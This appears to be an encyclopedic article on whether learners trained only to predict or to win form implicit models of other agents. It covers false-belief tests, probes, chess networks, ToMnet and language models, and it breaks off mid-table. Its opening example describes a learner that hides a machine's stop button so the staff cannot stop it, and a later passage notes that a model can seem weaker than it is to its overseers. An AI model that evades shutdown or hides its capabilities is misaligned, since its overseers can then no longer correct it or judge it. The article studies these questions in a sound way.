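# Implicit modeling of other agents by learners trained only to predict or to win

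## What it would mean for a learner to have no concept of people

An implicit model of another agent is information about that agent that forms inside an AI system even though nobody built a part to hold it. The subject belongs to machine learning but borrows from psychology, where researchers have argued since the 1970s about how to tell whether a creature understands other minds or only predicts behaviour. It matters to AI safety because of the hope that developers could build a capable system that knows nothing about people and therefore could not manipulate or outmanoeuvre them.

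Suppose a company trains an AI to design machinery and scores each design by how much the machine produces in a test hall. The staff occasionally stop a machine because something looks wrong. Nobody has given the AI any information about the staff. Could it still learn to design machines that the staff cannot stop?

Some researchers would like AI to have no models of people. The essay *Thoughts on Human Models* argues that when such a system produces a design that looks good to its inspectors, its appearance is better evidence of its quality, because the system could not have tailored it to their judgement. The essay adds that manipulating someone is much easier with a good psychological model of them, but concedes that even abstract tasks reveal some information about the people who set them.

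### Training by prediction and training by reward

A learner is a system whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward, and not from rules that someone wrote by hand. One sort of learner, a predictor, trains only to guess the next item in a sequence, such as a move in a board game or a word in a text. Write $x_1, \dots, x_T$ for the sequence and $\theta$ for the adjustable numbers in the network. Training searches for the $\theta$ that minimizes the prediction loss

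$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network gave to the item that in fact came next. If the network gave the right move a probability of 0.5, that move adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds only 0.11. People appear nowhere in the formula. But if people made the moves, any fact about them that sharpens the guesses will lower the loss.

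Training by reward concerns learners that act. Such a learner has a policy, which is the rule (usually a neural network) by which it chooses its next action from what it has observed. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything that might happen, including whatever other agents might do. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) makes this explicit for an agent that works with a different partner in each episode. Each partner has hidden traits $z$, and the average runs over $z$ as well as over events. The agent never receives $z$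 and can only infer it from how the partner behaves. Training rewards inferring $z$ only where the best action depends on $z$.

Suppose the machine-designing learner receives 10 units of reward for each day its machine runs and nothing for each day the staff stop it. If the stop button is beside the walkway, the staff stop the machine one day in five, so the expected daily reward is 8. If the button is behind a panel, they stop it one day in ten, and the expected reward is 9. Training will favour putting the button behind the panel. The learner needs only a correlation between layouts and scores for this to happen, because the staff affect its training only through the days without reward.

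So in the simplest version of the case the answer is yes, provided that stops happened during training and cost reward. It is harder to say how far a learner can get with such ignorance. The staff are the learner's overseers, meaning that they inspect, correct or stop it, and overseers adapt. They may notice the panel, unscrew it, and look out for panels from then on. A correlation that held last month may then fail, and it matters whether the learner has anything better to rely on.

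Designers can deliberately give a learner an explicit model of another agent, which is a component built to represent or predict that agent, often with its own training target. Mon-Williams and colleagues give the example of "Machine Theory of Mind", a framework by Rabinowitz and colleagues with specialised parts trained to infer what goes on inside other agents. An implicit model has no such component or target. If it forms at all, it forms in the network's general-purpose memory while the network trains for something else. Designers can avoid an explicit model by not building one, but an implicit model may still form, so whether one has formed must be determined for each trained network.

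### Three levels of response to another agent

"Knowing about people" covers several abilities with quite different requirements. For example, a warehouse robot might earn reward for each parcel it moves, while a guard switches it off whenever it blocks the fire exit.

At the least, the robot might have a conditioned response, meaning that its behaviour depends on what the guard does but it keeps no lasting estimate of her. When its camera shows an upright orange shape within five metres, the robot turns into the nearest side aisle. It would make the same turn for a coat rack on wheels with an orange vest on it. Once the vest is out of view, the robot retains no information about the guard.

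A trait estimate is an internal state that tracks a hidden property of a particular agent. For example, a quantity in the robot's memory rises each time tonight's guard is slow to reach the exit, and stays high while she is elsewhere. The robot uses this quantity to set how long it blocks the door. It therefore treats two guards differently if their past behaviour differed, even when they look the same at a given moment. The estimate is still narrow, because it doesn't apply to a technician who can cut the power from an office upstairs.

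A robot with a concept of an agent represents agents as having beliefs and goals, and it applies the same representation to new agents and new situations. The guard wants to switch the robot off and believes it is in aisle 4. The technician upstairs also wants to switch it off, and his own beliefs depend on a screen. A robot with this concept could leave its tracking beacon running in aisle 4 and work in aisle 7 on the first night anyone gave it a detachable beacon.

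All three can make the guard's interference ineffective, but they differ in how well this still works when the guard, the building or the method changes. They also show that "no concept of people" can mean different things. A robot may lack the concept and still estimate traits very well. Or it may have a general concept of an agent, learned entirely from other programs, that would apply to the first person it met.

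### The false-belief test

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the full ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. In the standard test, a child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

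The right answer is the basket. Leslie (2000) explains that to reach it, a child has to consider both what Sally wants and what she believes. The story makes her belief false because, if Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly by pointing to the marble, without thinking about Sally's mind.

In *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) gave the test to 27 typically developing preschoolers, 14 children with Down's syndrome and 20 autistic children. Every child answered both control questions correctly, which showed that they knew where the marble really was and remembered where it had been. On the question about Sally, 23 of the 27 preschoolers (85%) and 12 of the 14 children with Down's syndrome passed on both trials. Sixteen of the 20 autistic children failed on both, each time pointing to the marble's true location.

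A child can fail the false-belief task for reasons other than a missing concept, such as difficulty suppressing the urge to point at the marble. *1985 paper on the theory of mind* (Saxe, 2008) describes a control for this. Sally takes a Polaroid of the ball in its first location, Anne moves the ball, and the child says where the ball will be in the picture. This task is about as hard as the belief task but doesn't involve a mind. Autistic children passed it and failed the belief task.

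A version of the Sally-Anne test can be set in the warehouse. The guard parks the robot at dock A and goes to lunch, and a colleague moves it to dock B while she is away. To pass, the robot must predict that she will return to dock A, where she left it, rather than to dock B, where it is now.

### Reading behaviour and reading minds

A pass is harder to interpret than a failure, and researchers in animal behaviour have argued about why for decades. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, accept that chimpanzees form abstract categories of behaviour, such as "threat display", and use them to predict what will happen next, but doubt that the experiments show anything more. In one experiment, by Hare, Call and Tomasello, a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee faced each other across a room in which an experimenter hid food. The subordinate often went for the food if it alone had watched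 the hiding, and less often if the dominant had watched too. The subordinate may have been reasoning about what the dominant knew, but it would have behaved the same way if it were following the rule that a dominant that was present and facing the food will go after it.

Better controls do not remove the difficulty. In one, the experimenters let a dominant watch the hiding, then replaced it with another that had not. Subordinates that responded to the change might have reasoned that the newcomer was ignorant, but the rule also predicts their behaviour, since the newcomer had not been there facing the food. Povinelli and Vonk argue more generally that a chimpanzee has access to another's mind only through visible cues, and that any cue that could support a judgement about seeing or knowing could also support the prediction directly.

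The philosopher Robert Lurz named this the logical problem. As *Three Responses to the Logical Problem* quotes him, every mind-reading hypothesis has a complementary behaviour-reading hypothesis, built on the same observable cues. The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Hayley Clatterbuck* (2015) gives his definitions of the two. Mind readers have concepts such as *see* and *belief* and apply them to others in order to predict behaviour. Behaviour readers have no such concepts and rely on regularities that connect behaviour with the observable surroundings. *Snipping or Editing?* sets out a version by the philosopher Elliott Sober as two causal chains, here with D for the dominant and S for the subordinate:

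- Mind reading: D's behaviour → S's beliefs about D's behaviour → S's beliefs about D's mind → S's behaviour
- Behaviour reading: D's behaviour → S's beliefs about D's behaviour → S's behaviour

Both chains start and end in the same place, and an experimenter watching from outside can observe only those two points. Likewise, the robot at the docks predicts dock A whether it represents the guard's belief or has just learned that guards go back to where they last faced a robot.

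Povinelli and Vonk proposed an experiment to get around this problem. A chimpanzee first puts a red bucket and a blue bucket over her own head and finds that the red one makes everything dark while the blue one lets her see. She is then shown people wearing these buckets for the first time. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, no rule about how bucket-wearers behave can explain her choice, because she has never watched anyone wearing a bucket before.

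Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, tested 47 apes in this way. Each ape first handled a cloth barrier that was either opaque or translucent up close, though the two kinds looked identical from a distance. All the apes then watched the same video, in which a man saw an object go into one of two boxes and hid behind such a barrier while a rival moved the object and then took it away. Only the apes that had found the barrier opaque looked longer at the first box when the man came back to search. The evidence is modest, because among the 30 apes that looked at either box, the two groups differed in looking times (p = 0.033) but not in first glances.

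Kano and colleagues acknowledge that a behaviour-reading account can explain even these results. The apes may have learned that the barrier blocks a line of sight, then applied a rule they already had about where agents search for an object after losing sight of it. An intermediate possibility is that an animal can track where an agent last encountered an object, which is something like a belief about location, but cannot represent beliefs in general. Such an animal should fail when the agent is mistaken about what an object is. A robot with the same limitation would cope with a guard who looks for it in the wrong aisle, but not with one who mistakes it for a different robot.

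Halina argues in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology* that these experiments do not support mind reading and behaviour reading equally, because a hypothesis can fit the data without being supported by them. A scale that registers only whole kilograms cannot show that a runner lost less than half a kilogram, even if its reading fits the claim, because it would have given the same reading had the claim been false. Mind-reading hypotheses predicted a difference between conditions that might not have appeared. Behaviour reading fits either result, so on her account the positive results support only mind reading. She accepts that a rival explanation weakens the evidence if it has independent support.

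This seems right against a list of rules that someone drew up after the experiment. It helps less with trained networks, where independent support is often easy to find. A network may have gone through millions of episodes, and the regularity that the sceptic needs may be obvious in them. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, makes this kind of argument about a report by Townrow and Krupenye that bonobos point to hidden food more often for a human who doesn't know where it is than for one who does. Earlier trials had taught the bonobos that a human who watched the hiding would hand over the food anyway, so reward alone could explain why they seldom pointed for such a human. Tauzin adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1978 demand that tests of this ability be new to the subject. An experimenter can at least check whether a test is new to a trained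 network by searching its training record, but nobody has such a record for a chimpanzee.

### Probes and interventions

Networks have a second advantage as subjects, which is that an experimenter can copy out every number inside them. The usual instrument is the linear probe, a simple classifier that someone trains on a network's internal activity to test whether a given fact can be read from it. For the robot it would work as follows. Run the robot through a thousand nights with guards whose speed the experimenter knows. At a fixed moment each night, record the robot's memory as a list of numbers $h$, and label it "fast", "medium" or "slow". Train the probe on most of the nights and test it on the rest. In the notation of Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, the probe is

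$$\text{logits} = Wh + b.$$

The logits are scores, one for each possible answer, and the prediction is the answer with the highest score. If the memory holds 128 numbers, $W$ is a 3-by-128 table of weights and $b$ is a list of three offsets. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$ and leaves the robot's own network unchanged.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, as Belinkov (2021) argues at length in *Probing Classifiers*. Mon-Williams and colleagues train an identical probe on random numbers in place of the agent's memory. Hewitt and Liang, whose method Belinkov reviews, keep the memory and randomize the labels, so that the probe can succeed only by memorizing. They call the gap between accuracy on the true labels and accuracy on the random ones selectivity. If the guard probe scored 88% with the true labels and 80% with random ones, most of its success would be due to its capacity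 to memorize. Selectivity tends to be high for linear probes and low for more complex ones, which is a good reason to keep probes simple.

A selective and accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists several ways for a probe to mislead. The probe may have found something that is only correlated with the property. If slow guards mostly work nights, for example, a probe for slowness may be reading the robot's record of how dark it is. Or the property may be there, but the later layers of the network may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so that it could not help with the task, and a probe could still learn to read it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a starker case. On trials where a language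 model had just given the wrong answer, a probe of its final layer recovered the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance.

To find out about use, an experimenter has to intervene, which means changing the network's internal activity and watching what happens to its behaviour. One common method is activation patching. The experimenter runs the network on a source input $s$ and a target input $t$, copies a piece $i$ of the activity at layer $l$ from the first run into the second,

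$$h^{l}_{t,i} \leftarrow h^{l}_{s,i},$$

and lets the second run continue. Zhang and McCoy illustrate it with a sentence in which an actor will see a student, followed by a passive version that breaks off where "actor" belongs. The source sentence has a linguist in the actor's place. If a patch from the source run makes the model finish with "linguist", the copied activity was carrying the subject of the sentence. With the robot, one would copy its memory from a night with a slow guard into a night with a fast one. If it now lingers at the fire exit, the estimate of the guard's speed is doing some work.

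Probing and patching can disagree in both directions. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counts shapes in an image. In its last layers, probes could read the total from the positions of individual shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet patching those positions left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes did poorly at the same positions, but patching them flipped the answer. The second finding means that a failed probe is not enough to certify that a system has no model of people.

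Even a probe that detects something the model uses may rely mostly on features that have little effect on the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by breaking the model's activity down into thousands of small features. Of the 100 features that aligned best with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive, though this is far more than expected by chance. Removing features from the overlap flipped the answer on up to 27% of statements, compared with about 6% for features that only the probe favoured and 1% for random features. This is one probe in one model, so the proportions may well differ elsewhere.

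Interventions also have limits. A crude one can break the network, so Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still gave a valid answer each time. And as Huang and Chang note, a successful patch shows that some activity affects the output, but not what information it carries. The robot that lingers after a memory swap has a trait estimate and uses it, but this doesn't show that it represents beliefs. Evidence for a concept of an agent would have to come from cases in which the guard is mistaken. Some internal state would have to track where she thinks the robot is rather than where it is. The same state would have to serve for a technician the robot had never met, and editing it would have to change where the robot expects either of them to look.

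## Networks trained to predict other players' moves

A chess record without its header lists the players' moves and contains nothing else about them. Chess records are therefore a good way to test whether a network trained to predict moves also learns facts about the players from their choices alone.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small GPT-style networks on 16 million games from the public database of the chess website Lichess. The larger had 16 layers and 50 million parameters, and the smaller had 8 layers and 25 million. Each network received a game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and had to predict the next character. Karvonen did not give them the rules, a picture of the board or a reward for winning. The larger network still learned to produce legal moves 99.8% of the time.

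### Why prediction rewards an estimate of skill

Suppose every position has one best move, strong players choose it 80% of the time and weak players 40%, and half of all players are strong. Before a predictor has any evidence about the player, its best estimate of the chance that the next move is the best one is 60%, the average of the two rates.

The player then makes five best moves in a row. A strong player does this with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%, and a weak one with probability $0.4^5$, or about 1%. The first number is 32 times the second, so the odds are now 32 to 1 that the player is strong, and the best forecast rises to

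$$\frac{32}{33} \times 0.8 + \frac{1}{33} \times 0.4 \approx 0.79.$$

To see what this is worth, measure the prediction loss in bits, which means taking logarithms to base 2. If the player really is strong and the predictor's forecast is $q$, the expected loss on the next move is

$$-0.8 \log_2 q - 0.2 \log_2 (1-q).$$

The loss is about 0.854 bits at $q = 0.6$ and about 0.723 at $q = 0.79$. The minimum is 0.722, at $q = 0.8$, so five moves remove nearly all of the avoidable loss.

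The same calculation covers any hidden trait $z$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each value of the trait after $t$ moves, and the best forecast averages over those values:

$$p(z \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) \propto p(z) \prod_{i=1}^{t} p(x_i \mid z),$$

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \sum_z p(x_{t+1} \mid z)\, p(z \mid x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

In real chess each of these probabilities also depends on the position, which the example leaves out.

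The predictor doesn't have to remember the whole game to do this, only the current odds that the player is strong. Each best move doubles those odds, because strong players make the best move with probability 0.8 and weak players with probability 0.4. Each lesser move divides the odds by three, because the probabilities are then 0.2 and 0.6. The running odds are an estimate of a trait, and the network learns them purely because they lower the loss, so nobody has to design them in.

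Chess has far too many possible histories for a predictor to store a separate forecast for each one, which would otherwise let it do without the running number. Karvonen checked 100 of the network's own games against the training data, and by the tenth turn none of them matched any game in it.

In the example, perfect knowledge of a player's type would reduce the prediction loss by only about an eighth of a bit per move, averaged over strong and weak players. It would make no difference in positions with a single legal move, or anywhere else that strong and weak players do the same thing. Estimating skill can also make predictions worse. One in 33 of the players who open with five best moves is weak, and for that player the estimate raises the expected loss on the next move from 1.09 bits to 1.48. Training favours the estimate because it lowers the loss on average, but experiments are needed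 to show whether a given network learns it.

### What the chess networks learned

Karvonen first tested whether linear probes could recover the board from the network's internal activity. For each of the 64 squares, a probe classified the square as empty or as holding one of the six kinds of piece in either colour. The best probes of the 16-layer network were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a network of the same shape with random weights. Karvonen then subtracted the activity representing a pawn that the network was about to move, left the text of the game unchanged, and sampled new moves. If the network uses its internal board, the new moves should be legal on a board without the pawn. They were legal on that board 92% of the time, compared with 40.5% without the edit.

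Skill was harder to measure. Lichess gives every player an Elo rating, a measure of chess strength, and Karvonen used these ratings to train probes, though the networks never received them. A probe trained to predict White's exact rating between turns 25 and 35 was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe of an untrained network. The gap was small because most players were rated between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle was usually close. Karvonen therefore switched to a coarser question, whether White's rating was below 1550 or above 2050. The probe of the 16-layer network reached 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for its untrained counterpart. The smaller network's probe reached 88.6%, against 70.2%.

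A probe can recover skill well above chance even from an untrained network, which only scrambles the moves it receives. Part of the 90.5% therefore reflects how plainly the moves themselves reveal skill. The 21-point gain over the untrained network is the better measure of what training added.

To find out whether the networks use this information, Karvonen averaged the internal activity over 2,000 games between strong players and over 2,000 between weak ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a list of 512 numbers, a skill vector $v$. Adding a multiple of it to the activity $x$ at chosen layers,

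$$x' = x + \alpha v,$$

should make the network predict stronger moves if $\alpha$ is positive and weaker ones if it is negative. Karvonen had the altered networks play 5,000 games against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, counting a draw as half a win. The 16-layer network normally scored 69.6%. Subtracting the vector cut this to 11.9%, and adding it gave 72.3%.

The fall alone would prove little, because almost any damage makes a network play worse. To check for such damage, Karvonen confirmed that the altered networks still made legal moves more than 98% of the time. The rise is better evidence, though it is slight on an ordinary board. Karvonen suggests this is because the network was already playing about as well as it could, since the average rating in its training data, 1690, was higher than its own strength.

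In a second setting, Karvonen began each game with 20 random moves, and the 16-layer network's score dropped to 16.7%. Adding the skill vector raised it to 43.2%, recovering half of the loss. The score probably dropped because random moves look like the moves of very bad players, so a network trained to predict moves should predict more bad moves, and therefore play them. Karvonen's skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill.

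Those games had no bad players, but the network formed a lasting estimate of a player's weakness from randomly generated moves, and that estimate governed its own moves. This is strong evidence that the network estimates a trait, and it also shows how little else the estimate involves. The estimate may not even be of one player. Online sites usually pair opponents of similar strength, so a probe for White's rating could be measuring the general standard of play, and the skill vector came from whole games, not from one side's moves.

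Chess also gives a predictor little reason to model more about the players than their skill. Both players see the whole board, so neither can be mistaken about where a piece stands, and a predictor gains nothing by tracking their beliefs about its location. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), which builds on small chess language models of this kind, cites the findings as a sign that strong chess models represent "player-dependent context". The findings support this for skill, but Karvonen did not test whether the network represents a player's plans.

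Later chess models take the rating as an input, so they have no need to infer it, but they help to explain why a skill vector can improve play at all. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes one of them, Maia-3, which mimics human play at a chosen level. Its designers represent a rating $k$ as a point on a straight line between two learned vectors:

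$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000}.$$

A player rated 1200 gets 76% of the "weak" vector and one rated 2100 gets 58%. Karvonen's network had learned something similar without anyone designing it, a single direction in its activity that made play stronger or weaker.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) asks whether the predecessor, Maia-2, loses track of the important features of a position when it imitates a weak player, or registers them but fails to act on them. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which the network predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. They trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the network's internal activity. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy barely varied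 with the rating. When the researchers retrained only the final layer, which turns internal activity into a choice of move, the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

So Maia-2 keeps the information it needs to find the strong move even when it predicts the weak one. This fits Karvonen's finding that the skill probe worked best at the last layer, where an estimate of the player's skill could influence the choice between moves the network had already worked out. The result holds only for positions like those Jiao and colleagues selected, which Maia-2 can solve when set to a high rating. They also point out that an overseer who saw only the weak play would underestimate what the model could do.

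### A network built to predict agents

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, set out from the start to build a network that models others. Agent prediction was the training task, and the architecture reserved places for the results. The agents were small programs that moved around an 11-by-11 grid with walls and coloured objects. The observer, called ToMnet, has three parts:

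- The character net reads records of an agent's past episodes, converts each one into a list of numbers, and adds the lists up. The sum, $e_{\text{char}}$, is meant to capture what is distinctive about this agent.
- The mental state net reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode, together with $e_{\text{char}}$, and produces a second list, $e_{\text{mental}}$.
- The prediction net takes both lists and the present state of the grid, and gives probabilities for the agent's next step and for the object it will end up taking.

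The first experiment is close to the worked example above. Each agent had its own fixed probabilities for going up, down, left or right or staying put, and ignored its surroundings. Bayes' rule gives the best possible forecast after any number of observed moves, and ToMnet's forecasts came close to it. Rabinowitz and colleagues say this is unsurprising, since a network that must predict many different agents from little data should learn this kind of inference. In a later experiment, ToMnet could distinguish an agent that would cross the grid for its favourite object from one that took whatever was nearest, after seeing only one past episode.

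The false-belief experiment used agents that had a memory but could see only a 5-by-5 window around themselves. An agent got the most reward by first stepping on a star and then taking its favourite of four objects. There was a one-in-ten chance that the four objects would change places when the agent reached the star. If the swap happened outside the window, the agent kept heading for where it had last seen its favourite. ToMnet received the whole grid, which showed every swap.

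The researchers then staged a version of the Sally-Anne test. They led an agent past a blue object, its favourite, and on to the star, and in some runs they swapped the objects once it got there. The agent became much less likely to turn back towards the blue object's old spot if it could see the swap, but its behaviour didn't change if it couldn't. After training on 40 agents, ToMnet predicted this same pattern for 40 new ones. However, the agents ignored any swap more than two squares away, while ToMnet predicted that distant swaps would have some effect. In a mixed population, it also distinguished agents with wide views from those with narrow ones, using only their past behaviour.

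Rabinowitz and colleagues were most surprised that a ToMnet trained without any swaps produced much the same curves. Its training included no agents with this kind of false belief, so it cannot have memorized how such agents behave.

This rules out the simplest explanation, but ToMnet could still have learned that an agent heads for the place where its favourite object last came within its window. Episodes without swaps provide plenty of evidence for that rule, and following it is enough to pass the test. This is the intermediate ability, short of representing beliefs, that might also explain the ape experiments. A better test would use an agent that was wrong about what an object is, but the grids contained no such case. In a further experiment, the researchers trained ToMnet to report the agents' beliefs using reports that the agents themselves supplied, so that model was explicit.

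Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, object that ToMnet's internal lists are opaque and that no part of them is guaranteed to correspond to a belief or a desire. Nobody therefore knows where in the network to intervene. Their own network predicts which of 24 places a simulated pedestrian is heading to, with one channel for what the pedestrian wants and another for which places the pedestrian believes are open. Marking a place as closed in the belief channel lowered the predicted chance that the pedestrian would go there, although the effects were not simple. They could label the channels only because they had written the simulation and knew every pedestrian's beliefs. They argue that without such labels, nobody can distinguish a model that infers mental states from one that has learned a behavioural correlate of them.

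ToMnet combines what an agent prefers with what the agent has been able to see, even for agents it did not encounter in training. To count as a concept of an agent, this ability would have to work in new situations as well as for new individuals.

### Tests borrowed from infant research

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) tests this with short videos of simple shapes moving around a grid. In each episode, the observer watches eight videos of an agent behaving consistently, then one of two endings. In the preference task, for example, the agent goes to the same one of two objects eight times, always in roughly the same place. Then the objects trade places. In the expected ending, the agent goes to the same object in its new location, and in the unexpected ending, it goes to the other object at the old location. Researchers measure an infant's surprise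 by how long the infant looks, and a network's by its largest prediction error during the ending. The network passes if its error is larger for the unexpected ending, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

Three networks, all modelled on ToMnet, first trained on thousands of simpler episodes. In some, an agent walked a long way to a single object, and in others it chose consistently between two objects right beside it. The preference task combines the long walk with the choice between objects. Two of the networks scored about 48% on it because they mostly predicted that the agent would go to the closer object. The third scored 26.3%, well below chance, because it had learned that the agent favoured a place. All three did very well at predicting that an agent would take the shortest path, but two of them hardly distinguished an agent that had previously taken pointless detours from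 an efficient one.

Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, gave the same tests to 11-month-old infants over Zoom. In two experiments, the infants looked longer when the agent abandoned its object for the other one (p = 0.040 and p = 0.049) and when an efficient agent took a needless detour. The claim that babies outdo the networks rests on these results alone, since the infants showed no significant difference between the endings on the other four tasks. Stojnić and colleagues also conclude that infants expect efficiency even from an agent that has been inefficient before, but the support is weak because they infer this largely from failing to find a difference between two tasks. The finding about objects and places is more solid because it agrees with many earlier infant studies.

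Newer networks do better, though unevenly. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, compared the original three with a video transformer by Hein and Diepold and with their own network, IRENE. These are the percentages on five of the benchmark's tasks and sub-tasks:

| Task | Original three networks | Video transformer | IRENE |
|---|---|---|---|
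| The agent prefers an object, not a place | 26–48 | 80.8 | 48.5 |
| A preference belongs to one agent, not to all | 48–50 | 49.2 | 74.9 |
| Only efficient agents should stay efficient | 50–74 | 34.1 | 85.7 |
| The agent fetches a key when a barrier blocks its object | 47–63 | 64.2 | 83.5 |
| The agent ignores the key when the barrier blocks nothing | 55–78 | 91.9 | 52.4 |

The video transformer learned that agents prefer particular objects, but it applied the preference to any agent. IRENE tied preferences to individuals but was at chance on the basic preference task, perhaps because an object's location competes with its identity as a cue in that task, whereas the objects keep moving in the task with two agents. IRENE also received a list of the things in each frame, with one labelled as the agent, instead of raw video, so its designers had already identified which thing was acting.

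Designers can supply still more, as in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022), which applies a hand-built model that infers agents' preferences and efficiency by Bayes' rule. Bortoletto and colleagues left it out of their comparison, saying that it makes strong assumptions and that its scoring relied on classifiers trained on data resembling the test. The model's designers wrote in the idea that agents have goals, which a trained predictor would have to discover.

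The scores in the table are evidence about what training for prediction guarantees, not about how a large general-purpose model of 2026 would do, because all the trained networks are small and learned from the benchmark's own episodes. The original networks could estimate an agent's preference for one object over another, which is only a trait, when the objects lay next to the agent, but not when the agent had to walk. Although these networks had ToMnet's design and training task, with agents as the explicit target, what they learned did not carry over to a slightly different grid. ToMnet's success with false beliefs came from tests much closer to its training, in the same mazes with the same families of agents. That success is evidence that ToMnet could track preferences and lines of sight within that world, but not that it had a general concept of an agent. Even perfect scores on the benchmark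 could not have shown that a network had such a concept because, as Gandhi and colleagues note, the benchmark tests goals and preferences but not beliefs.

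## Language models and the beliefs of the people they read about

People write about what they want, what they know and what others have got wrong, so ordinary text reveals much more about them than a chess record, which shows little beyond the players' skill. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model only learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast collection of such text. Developers then usually train it further, with examples of good answers and with rewards, so that it follows instructions.

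If a product review begins, "I've owned six of these amplifiers and the bias drifts on every one," the rest will probably be technical and unhappy. A predictor that infers the reviewer's expertise and annoyance will predict the rest better, just as estimating skill helped the chess networks. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models make such inferences quite generally. While predicting the next word, a model can infer properties of an agent likely to have written the text so far, including goals and beliefs, and these then shape what it writes next. Andreas acknowledged that training text contains no direct evidence of any author's internal state, and that the models of 2022 made many errors.

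Predicting the next word of a story can require tracking what a character believes, as well as traits such as expertise and mood. For example, suppose Ada hides a letter in the desk and her brother moves it to the piano stool while she is out. The story continues, "Ada came home and went straight to the". A predictor that tracks only where the letter is will favour "piano", while one that tracks where Ada believes it is will favour "desk". A predictor does better on such sentences if it distinguishes beliefs from facts, but they make up a small share of all text, so only tests can show how much a model learns from them.

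### What pretraining produces

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave passages of this kind to 41 models whose weights anyone can download. In each passage a character puts an object in one place, and someone else moves it, either in front of the character or behind their back. The passage breaks off just before the word for the location. The researchers then compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two candidates:

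$$\text{log odds} = \log p(\text{start}) - \log p(\text{end}).$$

The result should be positive if the character missed the move and negative if the character saw it. Each of the 12 scenarios had 16 versions, which differed in which of the two places the passage mentioned first, among other things.

In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended reliably on what the character had seen, always in the right direction. The best models chose correctly in 74.5% of passages. These were 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, including the base version, which had only been pretrained. The average across models was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance, while people scored 82.7% on the same passages. Across the sample, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an accuracy gain of about 8 percentage points, and instruction tuning made no significant difference. The sample excluded the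 large commercial models, so these scores do not establish the limit of what pretraining can achieve.

Some apparent sensitivity to belief depended on a single verb. Both people and models chose the book's original location more often after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", whether or not John had seen the book being moved. Trott and colleagues suggest that writers often use "thinks" for beliefs that are doubtful or false, and a predictor can learn this pattern without working out what John saw. The verb affected people about as much as it affected the typical model, but what John had seen affected people more than it affected any of the models.

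### Finding a character's belief inside the network

Completions show that some models distinguish belief from fact, but not whether they do so with an internal state that represents the belief. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for such a state in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The model then receives a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk."

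Each statement has two labels, one for whether it is true and one for whether Noor believes it. The labels agree if she saw the swap and disagree if she missed it, so a probe that detected only whether the statement was true would match Noor's label half the time. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on every attention head, a component that moves information between words. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most probes predicted Noor's label no better than chance, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

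The researchers then trained probes to distinguish all four combinations of the two labels. This gave a direction in each head's activity for statements that were true for the character but false in fact. While the model answered new questions, they shifted the activity of the most informative heads along that direction, much as Karvonen had done with the skill vector in chess. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about characters' beliefs for Mistral and a second small model, DeepSeek-7B.

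| Model and condition | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions right |
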